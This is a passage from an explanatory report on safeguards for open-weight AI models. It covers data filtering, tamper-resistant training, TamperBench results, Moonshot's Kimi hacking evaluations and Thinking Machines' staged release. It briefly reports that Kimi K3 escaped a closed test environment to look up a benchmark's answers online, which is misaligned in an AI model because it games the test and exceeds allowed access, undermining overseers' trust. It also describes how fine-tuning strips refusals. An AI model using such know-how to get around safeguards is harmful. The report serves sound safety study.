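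O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the model falsehoods. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers with incorrect biology, and mixed the results into the final stage of training. Models trained on this material were perhaps slightly slower to learn the real subject later, but the researchers found no convincing advantage over filtering alone. The false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, and the researchers suspect that the vocabulary in them was enough to help the models guess.

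### Hazardous text placed in front of the model

Models trained on filtered data can still use information supplied in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Connecting a filtered model to a search engine might therefore make up for much of what the filter removed, at least where the information is easy to find online.

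How much this matters depends on what a user would gain. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone with a search engine could read the same pages without a model. But a model might combine scattered sources, or explain a paper the user could not follow. Casper and colleagues add that human experts search their own subject better than outsiders do, so a model without the background knowledge may search badly too. To their knowledge, nobody has tested this directly in large models.

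Adding circuit breaking stopped the filtered models from answering even when they had the abstract. But none of the defences, including this combination, held when the researchers both retrained a model and gave it the text, and someone with a private copy of the weights can do both. On a closed service, a developer could make use of the same weakness by filtering hazardous biology out of a model and then letting only approved researchers connect it to a database of the missing material.

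### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Filtering has to happen before a model is trained, but a developer with a finished model can try unlearning, which is further training intended to remove or block particular knowledge or behaviour. Circuit breaking is one example. Most unlearning methods train the model to do badly on a set of examples to forget and as well as before on a set to retain. A model can do badly on the first set either because it has lost the knowledge or because it no longer shows it in its output. An ordinary test may not distinguish between these, but further training often does.

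Tamper-resistant training includes the tampering in the training itself. A general form of the objective is to choose the weights θ that minimise

E[S(Tₐ(θ))] + λ · R(θ)

Here a is a simulated attack drawn from a set the developer chose, and Tₐ(θ) is the model's weights after that attack. S is the safety loss, which is high when the model gives harmful help, and E is the average over the simulated attacks. R is the loss on ordinary tasks, which rises as the model becomes less useful. The number λ sets how much usefulness counts relative to safety.

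The objective has two levels because computing Tₐ(θ) is itself a training problem. At the inner level, a simulated attacker starts from θ and adjusts the weights for some number of steps to make the model more harmful. At the outer level, the developer adjusts θ so that the attacker does badly. Ordinary safety tuning would replace S(Tₐ(θ)) with S(θ), which measures only how the model behaves before anyone changes it.

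Simulating a long attack at every outer step takes a lot of compute, so developers use short ones, but real attackers can train for longer or use a method outside the chosen set. A low λ may produce a model that resists tampering but has lost much of its usefulness, while a high λ may leave it useful but easy to alter. O'Brien and colleagues left out TAR, a well-known method of this kind by Tamirisa and colleagues, because it needed a lot of compute and was delicate to run.

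Booster, a related method, simulates only a single step of harmful training and penalises the model according to how much that step would make it better at producing harmful replies. Latent adversarial training disturbs the model's internal activations to provoke bad behaviour, then trains the model against that behaviour.

In 2026 Casper and colleagues reported that developers of such defences often claim resistance to thousands of harmful examples or more, but that even the best defences have lasted only several hundred steps in outside tests. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper put the figure lower, at a few dozen steps and perhaps a couple of hundred at best.

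### What TamperBench measured

Part of the problem is that researchers have tested their defences in different ways, often against attacks they chose themselves. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) introduced a common set of tests and applied it to 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, none larger than about 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had hardened against misuse.

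TamperBench tests nine kinds of tampering. Six fine-tune the model on harmful material, and two fine-tune it on harmless text, as a company might when adapting the model to its own work. The ninth leaves the weights alone and alters the model's internal activity while it runs. For each kind of fine-tuning and each model, the researchers tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the one that did the most damage, because an attack with badly chosen settings would not test a defence properly.

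An automated grader then scored the model's replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether it complied and how specific and convincing the replies were. To check that the model was still useful, the researchers tested it on a sample of MMLU-Pro, a general test of knowledge and reasoning. They counted an attack only if the MMLU-Pro score fell by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, some models would answer anything but lost most of their ability, which would make them of little use to an attacker. Qwen3-8B, for example, dropped from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro when the researchers looked only for the highest harm score.

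All 21 models reached a harm score above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. The ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Average scores for the six harmful kinds of fine-tuning ranged from 0.76 to 0.84, so an attacker would not need to find the best method. Fine-tuning on harmless text also made the models more harmful, but to a lesser degree.

Larger models were no better protected. In a smaller set of tests, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 under one kind of harmful fine-tuning, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. The smallest models refused about as rarely as the larger ones, but scored somewhat lower because their harmful answers were of lower quality.

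### How the defences ranked, and what they cost

The trade-off between durability and usefulness is clearest in the five hardened models. The table lists their refusal rates, averaged over the malicious kinds of tampering, and their MMLU-Pro scores before any tampering.

| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Highest harm score after tampering | Refusals after malicious tampering | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
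| No added defence | 0.88 | 10% | About 45% |
| TAR | 0.76 | 38% | 18% |
| CRL, which makes the model represent harmful requests so similarly that it cannot answer them in detail | 0.87 | About 9–13% | About 45% |
| Circuit breaking, latent adversarial training and ReFAT, which trains against simulated removal of refusals | Little or no improvement | About 9–13% | At least 40% |

TAR ranked first, but the model lost more than half of its score on the general test. Some of that loss occurred because the model often wrote out an answer when the test asked for a letter. Hossain and colleagues tried a more lenient grader, but the score rose only to 24%. The original TAR paper had reported a fall from 67.3% to 54.7% on an older version of the test.

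A damaged model also gives less useful answers to harmful requests, so part of TAR's lower harm score may reflect lost ability. The refusals are better evidence that TAR has some effect, since the TAR model still refused nearly four times as often as the unprotected one. The difference in harm scores was also larger with a second automated grader, averaging 0.41 with TAR and 0.76 without it under malicious tampering. Even so, few developers would give up that much of a model's ability for a safeguard that an attacker can still largely defeat.

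CRL barely reduced the model's usefulness and helped a little against accidental damage. After fine-tuning on harmless text, the model protected with CRL had an average harm score of 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the unprotected model. CRL made no real difference against deliberate attacks.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to Llama-3-8B, its instruction-tuned version, and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered the average harm score from 0.85 to 0.79 on the instruction-tuned Llama and had no effect on the other two models. Four more defences, including Booster and CRL, scored within 0.04 of the undefended versions of the instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen. The remaining two, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 40% to below 10%, yet the average harm score after tampering was still at least 0.70. CTRL's training data or settings may have caused the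 damage, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same data had a similar effect.

These results used the settings from each defence's original paper, which may not have suited the new models. The researchers adjusted the settings of Booster and a version of TAR, then tested them against a much weaker attack that used brief training on mostly harmless data. Booster then cut the harm score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, and the TAR variant cut it on the instruction-tuned Llama from 0.39 to 0.22. Against a full-strength attack, every version still ended with a harm score of 0.82 or higher. Protection against weak attacks could be useful to a company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its own servers because, unlike the developer of an open model, it can limit how long they train and screen their data.

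### Filtering compared with tamper-resistant tuning

The two experiments cannot directly show which approach is better, because they measured different things. Deep Ignorance tested whether a model knew the answers to biology questions, and TamperBench tested whether it would comply with harmful requests. TamperBench did not evaluate data filtering, though its software could be used for that.

Still, filtering has stronger evidence than tamper-resistant tuning for narrow, factual subjects. A detailed laboratory fact appears in only a small share of training documents, and a model not trained on them is unlikely to infer it from the rest. If a developer removes those documents, an attacker has to find equivalent ones and train the model on them. After tamper-resistant tuning, the knowledge is probably still in the weights, so the attacker only has to elicit it.

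The argument doesn't apply to general tendencies such as rudeness or compliance with harmful requests, because a model needs no particular facts to behave in these ways. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that Maini and colleagues had trained on data filtered for harmful content, and found that they did not consistently resist further training better than unfiltered models. In other tests, filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate with prompts, possibly because they had seen too little of it to learn to recognise and reject it. Developers therefore still need tuning to control such tendencies, even though it is fragile.

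Skills such as coding are harder to classify. A model learns to program from a huge amount of ordinary code, documentation and discussion, and much of what it learns is useful for both attack and defence. Finding and fixing a flaw in a program requires much the same understanding of the program as exploiting the flaw. Removing tutorials on attacks might take away some specialised techniques, but removing everything that contributes to hacking skill would also make the model much less useful to programmers. OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss is consistent with this, since most of that model's failures in hacking tests had little to do with security knowledge. Casper and colleagues list hacking as an unresolved case for filtering, and Moonshot has since tried filtering for it by removing cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

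How a developer filters also matters. Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that removing a whole scientific field can have a lasting effect, while removing a niche topic within one has not worked as well, possibly because a model can reconstruct a narrow topic from related material. Filters also differ in thoroughness, and OpenAI's filter for gpt-oss was much less thorough than the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

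Broad filtering removes useful knowledge along with the dangerous kind, and general tests do not measure this loss well. A vaccine researcher may want the virology that was filtered out, and will get little help from a model that was never trained on it. Mistakes in filtering are also much harder to fix than mistakes in tuning, because a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that the filter missed something, and might then have to start again. For a developer releasing a model that could otherwise help with biological weapons, filtering looks worthwhile despite these drawbacks, with circuit breaking or a similar method added. Neither is a reason to assume that the model will stay safe in the hands of a capable attacker.

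### The open technical problems

The survey by Casper and colleagues sets out 16 technical problems, in five areas, that researchers would need to solve to manage the risks of open models.

| Area | What researchers do not yet know |
|---|---|
| Training data | Which harms filtering can prevent; how to filter across languages, images and larger models; whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data |
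| Tamper resistance and unlearning | How to make unlearning last; how to give a model false beliefs about hazardous procedures without side effects; how to stop it from using harmful text that it retrieves |
| Tests under tampering | How to build shared, rigorous tests; which modifications a worst-case test should include; which attacks are necessary and which are redundant; how to test thousands of models |
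| Staged release | How to keep the private part of a partly released model secret; how to make such a model fast enough; whether special hardware or encryption could restrict who runs it |
| Tracing models | How to mark a model so that the mark survives changes; how to work out which model another came from; how to prove what training a model has had |

TamperBench partly meets the need for shared tests. It covers more kinds of attack than most earlier work, but it leaves out some ways of altering a model, such as merging two models or compressing one. Its main results also come from models far smaller than the leading open ones. *Deep Ignorance* released both its filtered and unfiltered models, so other researchers can study how a model that never learned something differs internally from one that did. This may help them design unlearning methods that imitate real ignorance.

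Judging by their own documents, developers have adopted little of this so far. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open models of 2025, one per organisation. Six reports mentioned selecting training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two, and some of those passages concerned data for later tuning, not pretraining. Only OpenAI's report on gpt-oss described tests under tampering. None mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or ways of tracing a model. Developers may do more than they report, but Casper and colleagues think private companies currently have limited incentives to develop strong safeguards for open models.

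## Moonshot's Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro: removing cyberattack material from training

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to limit the hacking skill of Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing security material from part of the model's training. Moonshot reported that the released version still solved 81% of the tasks in the company's test of exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for an unfiltered version and 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3.

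### Kimi K3 and the days before its weights came out

Moonshot offered each model as a service first and published the weights later. K3 became available on 16 July 2026 through Moonshot's apps and its API, the interface that lets other programs use a model. Moonshot had promised the weights by 27 July and released them on time under a restrictive licence, as the newsletter Data Points noted in *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. K3.1 Pro became available on 23 October, and its weights followed on 4 November. K3 was effectively closed for eleven days and K3.1 Pro for twelve, during which Moonshot could still have changed the model or cancelled the release of its weights. But Moonshot had announced both deadlines in advance, which left outsiders little time to find anything that might change its mind.

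According to Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and was the first open model of that size. At about four bits each, its weights take up roughly 1.4 terabytes, some 17 times the memory of the single graphics card that can run gpt-oss-120b. Moonshot recommends running K3 on linked systems of at least 64 AI chips. Few individuals could run a private copy, but a company, a government or a well-funded criminal group could rent the machines.

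The launch post reports no safety tests. It warns that K3 can be too proactive and may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when a request is ambiguous or a small problem comes up. Moonshot advises developers who need firm limits to write them into the system prompt. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that in August K3 escaped from a closed test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online.

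### What the British and American governments found

On 23 July, four days before the weights were due, the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published what they called a preliminary joint assessment of K3's hacking ability. They ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and CAISI (2026) gives detailed results for two of them.

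One was ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. An exploit uses such a flaw to gain control over the software. Testers give a model a flaw and record which milestones it reaches: triggering a crash, reading and writing memory that should be off limits, diverting the program from its normal course, and finally running code of the attacker's choosing. Only the last milestone lets an attacker take over the target.

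K3 scored 32%, ahead of the 24% for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the best open model at hacking in June. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the top US models averaged 76.2%. The difference was starkest at the final milestone, which K3 did not reach on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading US models reached it on an average of 20.

The other test was the 32-step simulated attack that AISI had used on GLM-5.2. The model starts with access to a network of about 20 machines in four sections and has to work its way through it. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the most capable US models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven out of ten.

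From that one success, AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. One success in ten attempts gives only a rough estimate of its success rate. An attacker who can keep trying does not need a reliable model, because at that rate seven attempts give a slightly better than even chance of at least one success. On a real network, though, the first failed attempt might alert the defenders. The simulated network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the testers did not penalise actions that would have set off alarms. It also had a deliberately built path for the attacker to find, which a real network may not have.

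K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. That finding covers the tasks in the assessment, and does not show that K3 would help someone who openly asked for ransomware. It also affects how to read the comparison with the US models, which AISI and CAISI tested with system-level safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The public versions have those safeguards on, and they can interfere even with ordinary programming. Moonshot AI reports in the footnotes to its launch post that OpenAI's cybersecurity guard intervened on 10% of the tasks when Moonshot ran GPT-5.6 Sol on an internal coding benchmark. On another coding test, a weaker model took over from Claude Fable 5 on 35% of the tasks. K3 was far less capable than these models, but its full ability was available to the public.

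The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI cautioned against complacency about the gap. AISI and CAISI based their estimate of K3's overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone. The estimates for other models drew on more tasks from more areas of security, so K3's estimate has a wider margin of error. AISI had said in its earlier study of the gap between open and closed models that it would test K3 on the same basis as GLM-5.2 once the weights were public.

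The security company Irregular ran K3 on its own machines and came to a similar view. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports strong results on short technical tasks, including some on browser exploitation and memory corruption. K3 was also the first open model Irregular had seen complete a challenge in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.2 had often managed the reconnaissance or the first break-in, but never a whole challenge. At the end of 2025 no publicly evaluated model had solved any CyScenarioBench challenge, and closed models began to do so only in early 2026. On the hardest set of tasks, which requires open-ended research into flaws in real systems, K3 made progress but completed none.

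Irregular thinks the remaining gap between K3 and the best closed models comes more from differences in reliability than in basic security knowledge. The closed models were better at keeping a long operation coherent, recovering from setbacks and turning partial progress into a finished attack. Filtering security material out of training would do little to stop a model from gaining those abilities, since it can learn them from any long and difficult task.

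### What Moonshot removed from K3.1 Pro

K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more post-training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes reinforcement learning across hundreds of areas of work at once. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) lists coding, 3D design, financial research and long-running agent tasks among the areas Moonshot expanded.

The model got better at finding and exploiting flaws as this training grew. According to Maier's summary of the announcement, Moonshot traced the improvement to two sources. Some of it came from mid-training, a stage between pretraining and final tuning in which a developer continues training the model on a more selective mix of text. Moonshot's mix was general but included material about security. The rest came from reinforcement learning, which included some security tasks.

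For the open release, Moonshot removed the security-related data at both stages and kept the general coding tasks. Maier comments that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack and that it learned the skill from broad coding data. That seems true of the mid-training text, but security tasks in reinforcement learning do train a model in security, even if the developer only wanted to improve its programming.

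Moonshot's filtering was more limited than the filtering in the Deep Ignorance experiment, which began with untrained models. K3.1 Pro retained anything K3 had learned about security in pretraining, so Moonshot's filter could only reduce what the later training added.

### How much difference the removal made

Moonshot measured the effect on an internal test built from recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel and Node.js. The model gets the source code, a short hint and the finished program, with the usual protections against exploits switched on. It has three attempts at each task. To solve one, it must run code of its own choosing, which K3 never did on ExploitBench.

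| Model | Share of tasks solved | Equivalent on a test of 21 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| K3.1 Pro with nothing removed | 90.5% | 19 |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% | 18 |

Without the removal, the new training would have raised the score by 57.2 points, from 33.3% to 90.5%. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth, and the resulting model still solved well over twice as many tasks as K3.

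The last column of the table is inferred from the percentages. The test must have had at least 21 tasks to produce all four scores, but it may have had more. If it had 21, the filtered model solved two fewer than the unfiltered one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) describes the unfiltered version only as "similar", so the two may also have differed in other ways. The improvement from K3 to the released model would be ten tasks, which is much less likely to be due to chance. Moonshot's figures are therefore stronger evidence that the later training greatly increased the model's hacking ability than that the filter reduced it.

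Allowing three attempts also makes the two versions look more alike, because the extra attempts help the weaker model more. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, a score of s would imply a success rate of 1 − (1 − s)^(1/3) on each attempt, or about 13% for K3, 54% for the unfiltered version and 43% for the released one. By this measure, the removal reversed more than a quarter of the rise. Even so, an attacker would need an average of only 2.4 attempts per success instead of 1.8. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so these rates are only illustrative, but most of the new skill remained on either measure.

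By Moonshot's count, the unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro would have scored above DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash on hacking tasks, while the released version scored slightly below it. This makes it easier to argue that releasing K3.1 Pro adds little risk beyond what V4.1-Flash already poses. However, each difference would amount to only one task on a 21-task test.

### Why most of the skill remained

An attacker exploiting a flaw in the Linux kernel has to follow data through a large body of unfamiliar code, work out what the memory will contain at a given moment, write a small program, and find out why it fails. A programmer fixing an ordinary crash does nearly all of this too. Moonshot kept the general coding tasks in training, and each one that rewarded the model for finding a difficult bug probably made it a little better at writing exploits.

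The new training also suited K3's weaknesses. If Irregular is right that K3 mainly lacked the reliability to finish long operations, a lot of reinforcement learning on long-running tasks was likely to help, even if none of those tasks involved security.

Moonshot's test may also understate the effect of the removal. Filtering is best at removing specific knowledge, such as where flaws of a certain type tend to occur, and the test's hint and source code provide some of that knowledge. The models in the Deep Ignorance experiment did well on filtered topics when the prompt contained the relevant text. The filter might have lowered K3.1 Pro's score more if the model had to find flaws without a hint. But a real attacker could also supply hints, at least for flaws already disclosed, because the disclosures describe them. Irregular observed that K3 was good at adapting publicly known techniques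 to new surroundings.

A broader filter could have removed more, but it would have had to cut material on memory errors, debugging and the inner workings of operating systems, which would have damaged the coding skill Moonshot competes on. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%.

### Moonshot's rule for releasing weights

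Moonshot presented the removal as one application of a wider principle, that its open releases should not push forward the "absolute frontier" of hacking skill, meaning the best that any model, open or closed, can do. According to Maier, the company added that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and that capability should spread gradually. Moonshot also argued that open models let more organisations inspect their own code, including old systems that rarely get a security review. The announcement came about a week after China proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools.

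The principle has merits. Few developers of open models say so specifically when they would hold back, and Moonshot published its comparison even though it makes the company's own filter look modest. Maier suggests asking other developers, open and closed, to report the same comparison.

However, Moonshot's rule loosens as closed models improve, a weakness it shares with OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o3. If closed models become able to break into well-defended hospitals or power grids, the rule would allow an open model to do the same a few months later. It sets no fixed limit on how dangerous an open model can be.

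The rule also counts a skill as already available once a closed model has it. That is doubtful, because the safeguards around the closed US models may have kept would-be attackers from using the skill until an open model offered it without such safeguards. An open model can therefore stay behind the frontier, as the rule requires, and still give many people a skill they could not use before.

Moonshot has not published its test, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison with closed models or see how hard the tasks are.

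### What AISI found after the release

On 8 December, 34 days after the weights came out, AISI published results for K3.1 Pro on its new simulated networks, which had stronger defences than the one K3 had attacked in July. One, Doing Life, represents a small company that has followed basic security guidance, with real-time antivirus software on every machine, weaker login methods disabled and patches installed. K3.1 Pro completed the attack on this network in three of ten attempts and Claude Mythos 5 in two, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Ten attempts are too few to say which model is better. Neither completed the hardest network, Zero Energy.

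In *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, Faisal (2026) says that both models had the same supporting software and standard security tools, and no internet connection. AISI tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards disabled. It tested K3.1 Pro as released, through an API, and the model did not refuse any tasks. Any filters on that API evidently did not prevent the attacks. A successful run cost about $42.

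These results support Moonshot's claim to be behind the frontier. Mythos 5 dates from June, about five months before the K3.1 Pro weights, and AISI notes that Mythos 5 is not Anthropic's most capable model. But AISI also describes K3.1 Pro as the first open model to reach this level. Moonshot kept to its rule, yet the release still greatly increased what anyone with enough computing power can do without a developer's oversight. AISI tested only the released model, so its results measure the skill that remained, not how much the filter removed.

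Moonshot did not report what happens when someone trains the security material back in. In the Deep Ignorance experiment, filtering held up against further training on a subject where good material is scarce and expensive to assemble. But descriptions of security flaws, working examples and practice puzzles are widely available online, and a computer can check whether an exploit works, which makes hacking well suited to reinforcement learning. The main obstacle would be the model's size, because retraining 2.8 trillion parameters takes a large cluster of chips and people who know how to use it.

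A group with those resources might be able to exceed the 90.5% that the unfiltered version scored. Moonshot trained that version for hundreds of kinds of work, of which security was a small part, whereas OpenAI trained a model specifically for hacking in its worst-case test of gpt-oss. That extra training added little to gpt-oss, but K3.1 Pro is a much stronger model, and Moonshot has not reported a comparable test.

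## Thinking Machines' Inkling: judging added risk and releasing in stages

Thinking Machines, an American startup led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, ran a worst-case test on its first open-weight models, Inkling (15 July 2026) and Inkling-Small (30 July). *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a company blog post from 31 July 2026, explains how it decided to publish them. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. The post also describes a plan to widen access to models in stages, ending with open weights.

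### Is the model safe, and is the world ready?

Thinking Machines considers both the model and the world's readiness for it. It assesses which harmful tasks the model can complete, how easily people can get hold of it, and what happens when someone removes its guardrails. It also considers whether organisations can patch their systems early and catch attacks in progress, and whether researchers have built good defensive tools. The same model could therefore be too risky to publish this year but acceptable next year if defences improve.

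In practice, Thinking Machines decided to release Inkling mainly by comparing it with other open models. At the launch, the company said Inkling was not the strongest model available, open or closed, and promoted it as a good base for customisation. It has not settled how to measure readiness, so it has mostly yet to put that half of its approach into practice.

### What the tests covered

Thinking Machines' own staff ran three sets of tests. The first covered hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and tested both the model's knowledge and its ability to apply that knowledge in realistic settings. The second covered misuse more broadly, including tasks in which the model uses software tools. The third paired harmful prompts with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages. It used text, images and audio because Inkling accepts all three, and a model that refuses a typed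 request might answer the same request when it is spoken. In each set, both models did about as well as other open models.

Four outside organisations tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI tried to get it to break Thinking Machines' rules for its behaviour. Handshake AI tested how it treated vulnerable users, in areas such as suicide, eating disorders and child safety. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous skills in weapons and hacking. Apollo Research looked for sabotage, scheming (pursuing hidden aims), and signs that the model could tell when someone was testing it.

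The company also fine-tuned the model to estimate its worst-case capability, much as OpenAI had done for gpt-oss. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes versions of the model with refusals suppressed.

Thinking Machines describes Inkling's results on weapons and hacking tests without giving scores, so readers can't check its claim that any lead over other open models was immaterial. OpenAI published gpt-oss's score on each test, which let readers see where it was slightly ahead of other open models.

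The model cards give scores for refusals on FORTRESS, a public benchmark that tests how models handle requests related to weapons and violence, along with harmless requests that look similar. Higher scores are better on both parts.

| Model | Harmful requests | Harmless look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 78.0% | 95.9% |
| Inkling-Small | 71.6% | 96.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 (open) | 86.3% | 90.1% |
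| Nemotron 3 Ultra (open) | 77.6% | 90.5% |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 71.3% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 (open) | 65.6% | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open) | 36.0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | 82.4% | 98.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 (closed) | 96.0% | 55.1% |

At launch, Thinking Machines said Inkling had the strongest built-in safeguards of any open model in its comparison, which left out MiniMax M2.7. Two weeks later, Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) included MiniMax M2.7, which scored higher than Inkling on harmful requests but also refused more harmless ones. Inkling's balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones is still among the best in the table. StrongREJECT, a test of plainly harmful requests, is less informative because every model on the two cards scored above 97%.

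According to both model cards, the models sometimes comply with harmful requests that are framed as role-play or worded indirectly. Thinking Machines advises anyone running the models to add external moderation, such as the guard model Llama Guard. None of these refusal scores measures the worst case.

### What marginal risk measures

Thinking Machines based its decision on marginal risk. Let A stand for all the models and tools that people can already get, and R(A) for the harm to expect from their misuse over some period. The marginal risk of releasing a model m is

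R(A + m) − R(A)

The absolute risk is R(A + m), the total risk once m is available. If the models in A can already do everything harmful that m can do, just as easily, then m's marginal risk is close to zero, even when the absolute risk is high.

Ease of use matters as much as capability. Thinking Machines says that showing a model doesn't advance the frontier of dangerous skills is not enough, and that it also considered whether Inkling's accessibility, range of inputs or ease of customisation could make existing skills easier to use. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) describes the smaller model's performance as comparable to Inkling's at a quarter of the size. In compressed form, Inkling needs at least 600 gigabytes of graphics memory, or four of Nvidia's B300 chips, while Inkling-Small needs 180 gigabytes and runs on one. Judged on skills alone, Inkling-Small would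 appear to add almost nothing, but many more people could afford to run it privately.

The result also depends on what a developer counts as already available. Thinking Machines compared Inkling with other open models. This is a stricter standard than Moonshot's comparison with closed models, because safeguards prevent some attackers from using the closed models' capabilities.

### How small steps add up

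Suppose the best public open model scores 20 on a test of some dangerous skill, and specialists expect any model scoring 50 to give attackers serious help. Each developer compares its new model with the best one already public and treats a lead of up to 4 points as immaterial. Successive releases could then score 24, 28, 32 and so on, with the eighth scoring 52. Each developer could truthfully report a lead of only 4 points, but together the eight releases would have added 32 points and passed 50. With a new leader every six weeks, this would take less than a year.

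The comparison in this example fails even though everyone tests honestly and carefully, because its baseline rises with every release. If the developers had kept measuring from the original 20, the second release would already have exceeded the 4-point allowance. Real increases are also hard to detect, because a few points may be within a test's margin of error.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel make this objection to OpenAI's decision on gpt-oss in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, saying that it relied on "a moving target" and had no external oversight. Models have improved quickly since then. Thinking Machines released its next small model, Inkling 2 Small, in November, barely three months after Inkling-Small. It scored 31 on a general index of ability, 18 points higher than Inkling-Small, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026). Dangerous skills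 need not improve at the same rate as general ones, but a comparison made in July was plainly out of date by November.

The eighth developer could reasonably reply that if it held its model back, attackers would use the one that scores 48 and lose only 4 points of capability. If a rival was about to publish an equal model, they would lose those 4 points for only a few weeks. Özcan and colleagues note that within weeks after gpt-oss came out, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. If OpenAI had kept gpt-oss private, attackers would not have had to wait long for a substitute.

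The reply is right about what one developer can achieve alone, but it fails as a rule for all developers, since each of the eight could give the same reply and the open models would still reach 52. It also depends on equally capable models being available or imminent, which the developer of the leading open model often can't claim. A release also helps other developers build new models, in addition to helping today's attackers. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines used data generated by existing open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in Inkling's final training phase. Holding back a leading model might therefore also slow the development of later ones.

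Marginal risk is a sensible way to judge how much good a single refusal to publish would do, but developers can't use it to decide when to stop publishing. For that they need a fixed limit on absolute risk, which Wallace and colleagues also wanted them to consider. Such a limit would achieve little unless most companies that make leading open models accepted it.

### Opening access in stages

A developer can widen access to a model in stages. Under Thinking Machines' plan, a limited group might get access first through a monitored service, then the general public, and the weights would be published last. The company compares the early period to security researchers reporting a software flaw privately so that the vendor can patch it before attackers learn of it. Anthropic did something similar in Project Glasswing, giving selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that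 they could secure their systems.

Hosted fine-tuning is the stage between the ordinary service and open weights. Customers train the model on their own data, with their own training methods, but the weights stay on the provider's servers, so the provider can still monitor use, apply filters and revoke access. However, customers can do more harm than they could through a chat service, because fine-tuning can weaken the model's refusals. Thinking Machines sells hosted fine-tuning through its Tinker platform, so it has a commercial reason to favour this stage as well as a safety one.

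Thinking Machines would give vetted defenders this kind of access so they can build tools. For example, the winning team in a cyber competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws. Vetted safety researchers would get access to the model's internal workings. The company would then monitor public use to learn what people try to do with the model while the company can still intervene.

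Thinking Machines accepts that defenders need capable models to prepare, but that each expansion of access also lets in more people who might misuse them. It says the stages have to move quickly or the lessons from them will be obsolete. The sequence need not end with open weights. The company has not yet decided what evidence should justify each step, how to allow for uncertainty, or what should make it stop, and it promises a more detailed framework.

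Thinking Machines didn't release Inkling itself in stages. The model became available for download and for fine-tuning on Tinker on the same day. Inkling-Small had a two-week preview before its weights came out. The company made its first real use of the plan with Inkling 2 Small, a model with 594 billion parameters. According to *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), the company launched it on Tinker with closed weights on 5 November and intended to publish the weights the following week, after outside safety testing. Customers could therefore fine-tune the model before the testers had finished. That is defensible, because the company could have cut off access if the testers had found something serious. But a week is only long enough to complete some tests, and it gives defenders very little time to use the model to improve their security.

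Two weeks later the company released a much smaller open-weight model. TrustList's *Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) gives the model's download size as about 20 gigabytes, small enough for a single workstation.

### Two proposals for tiers

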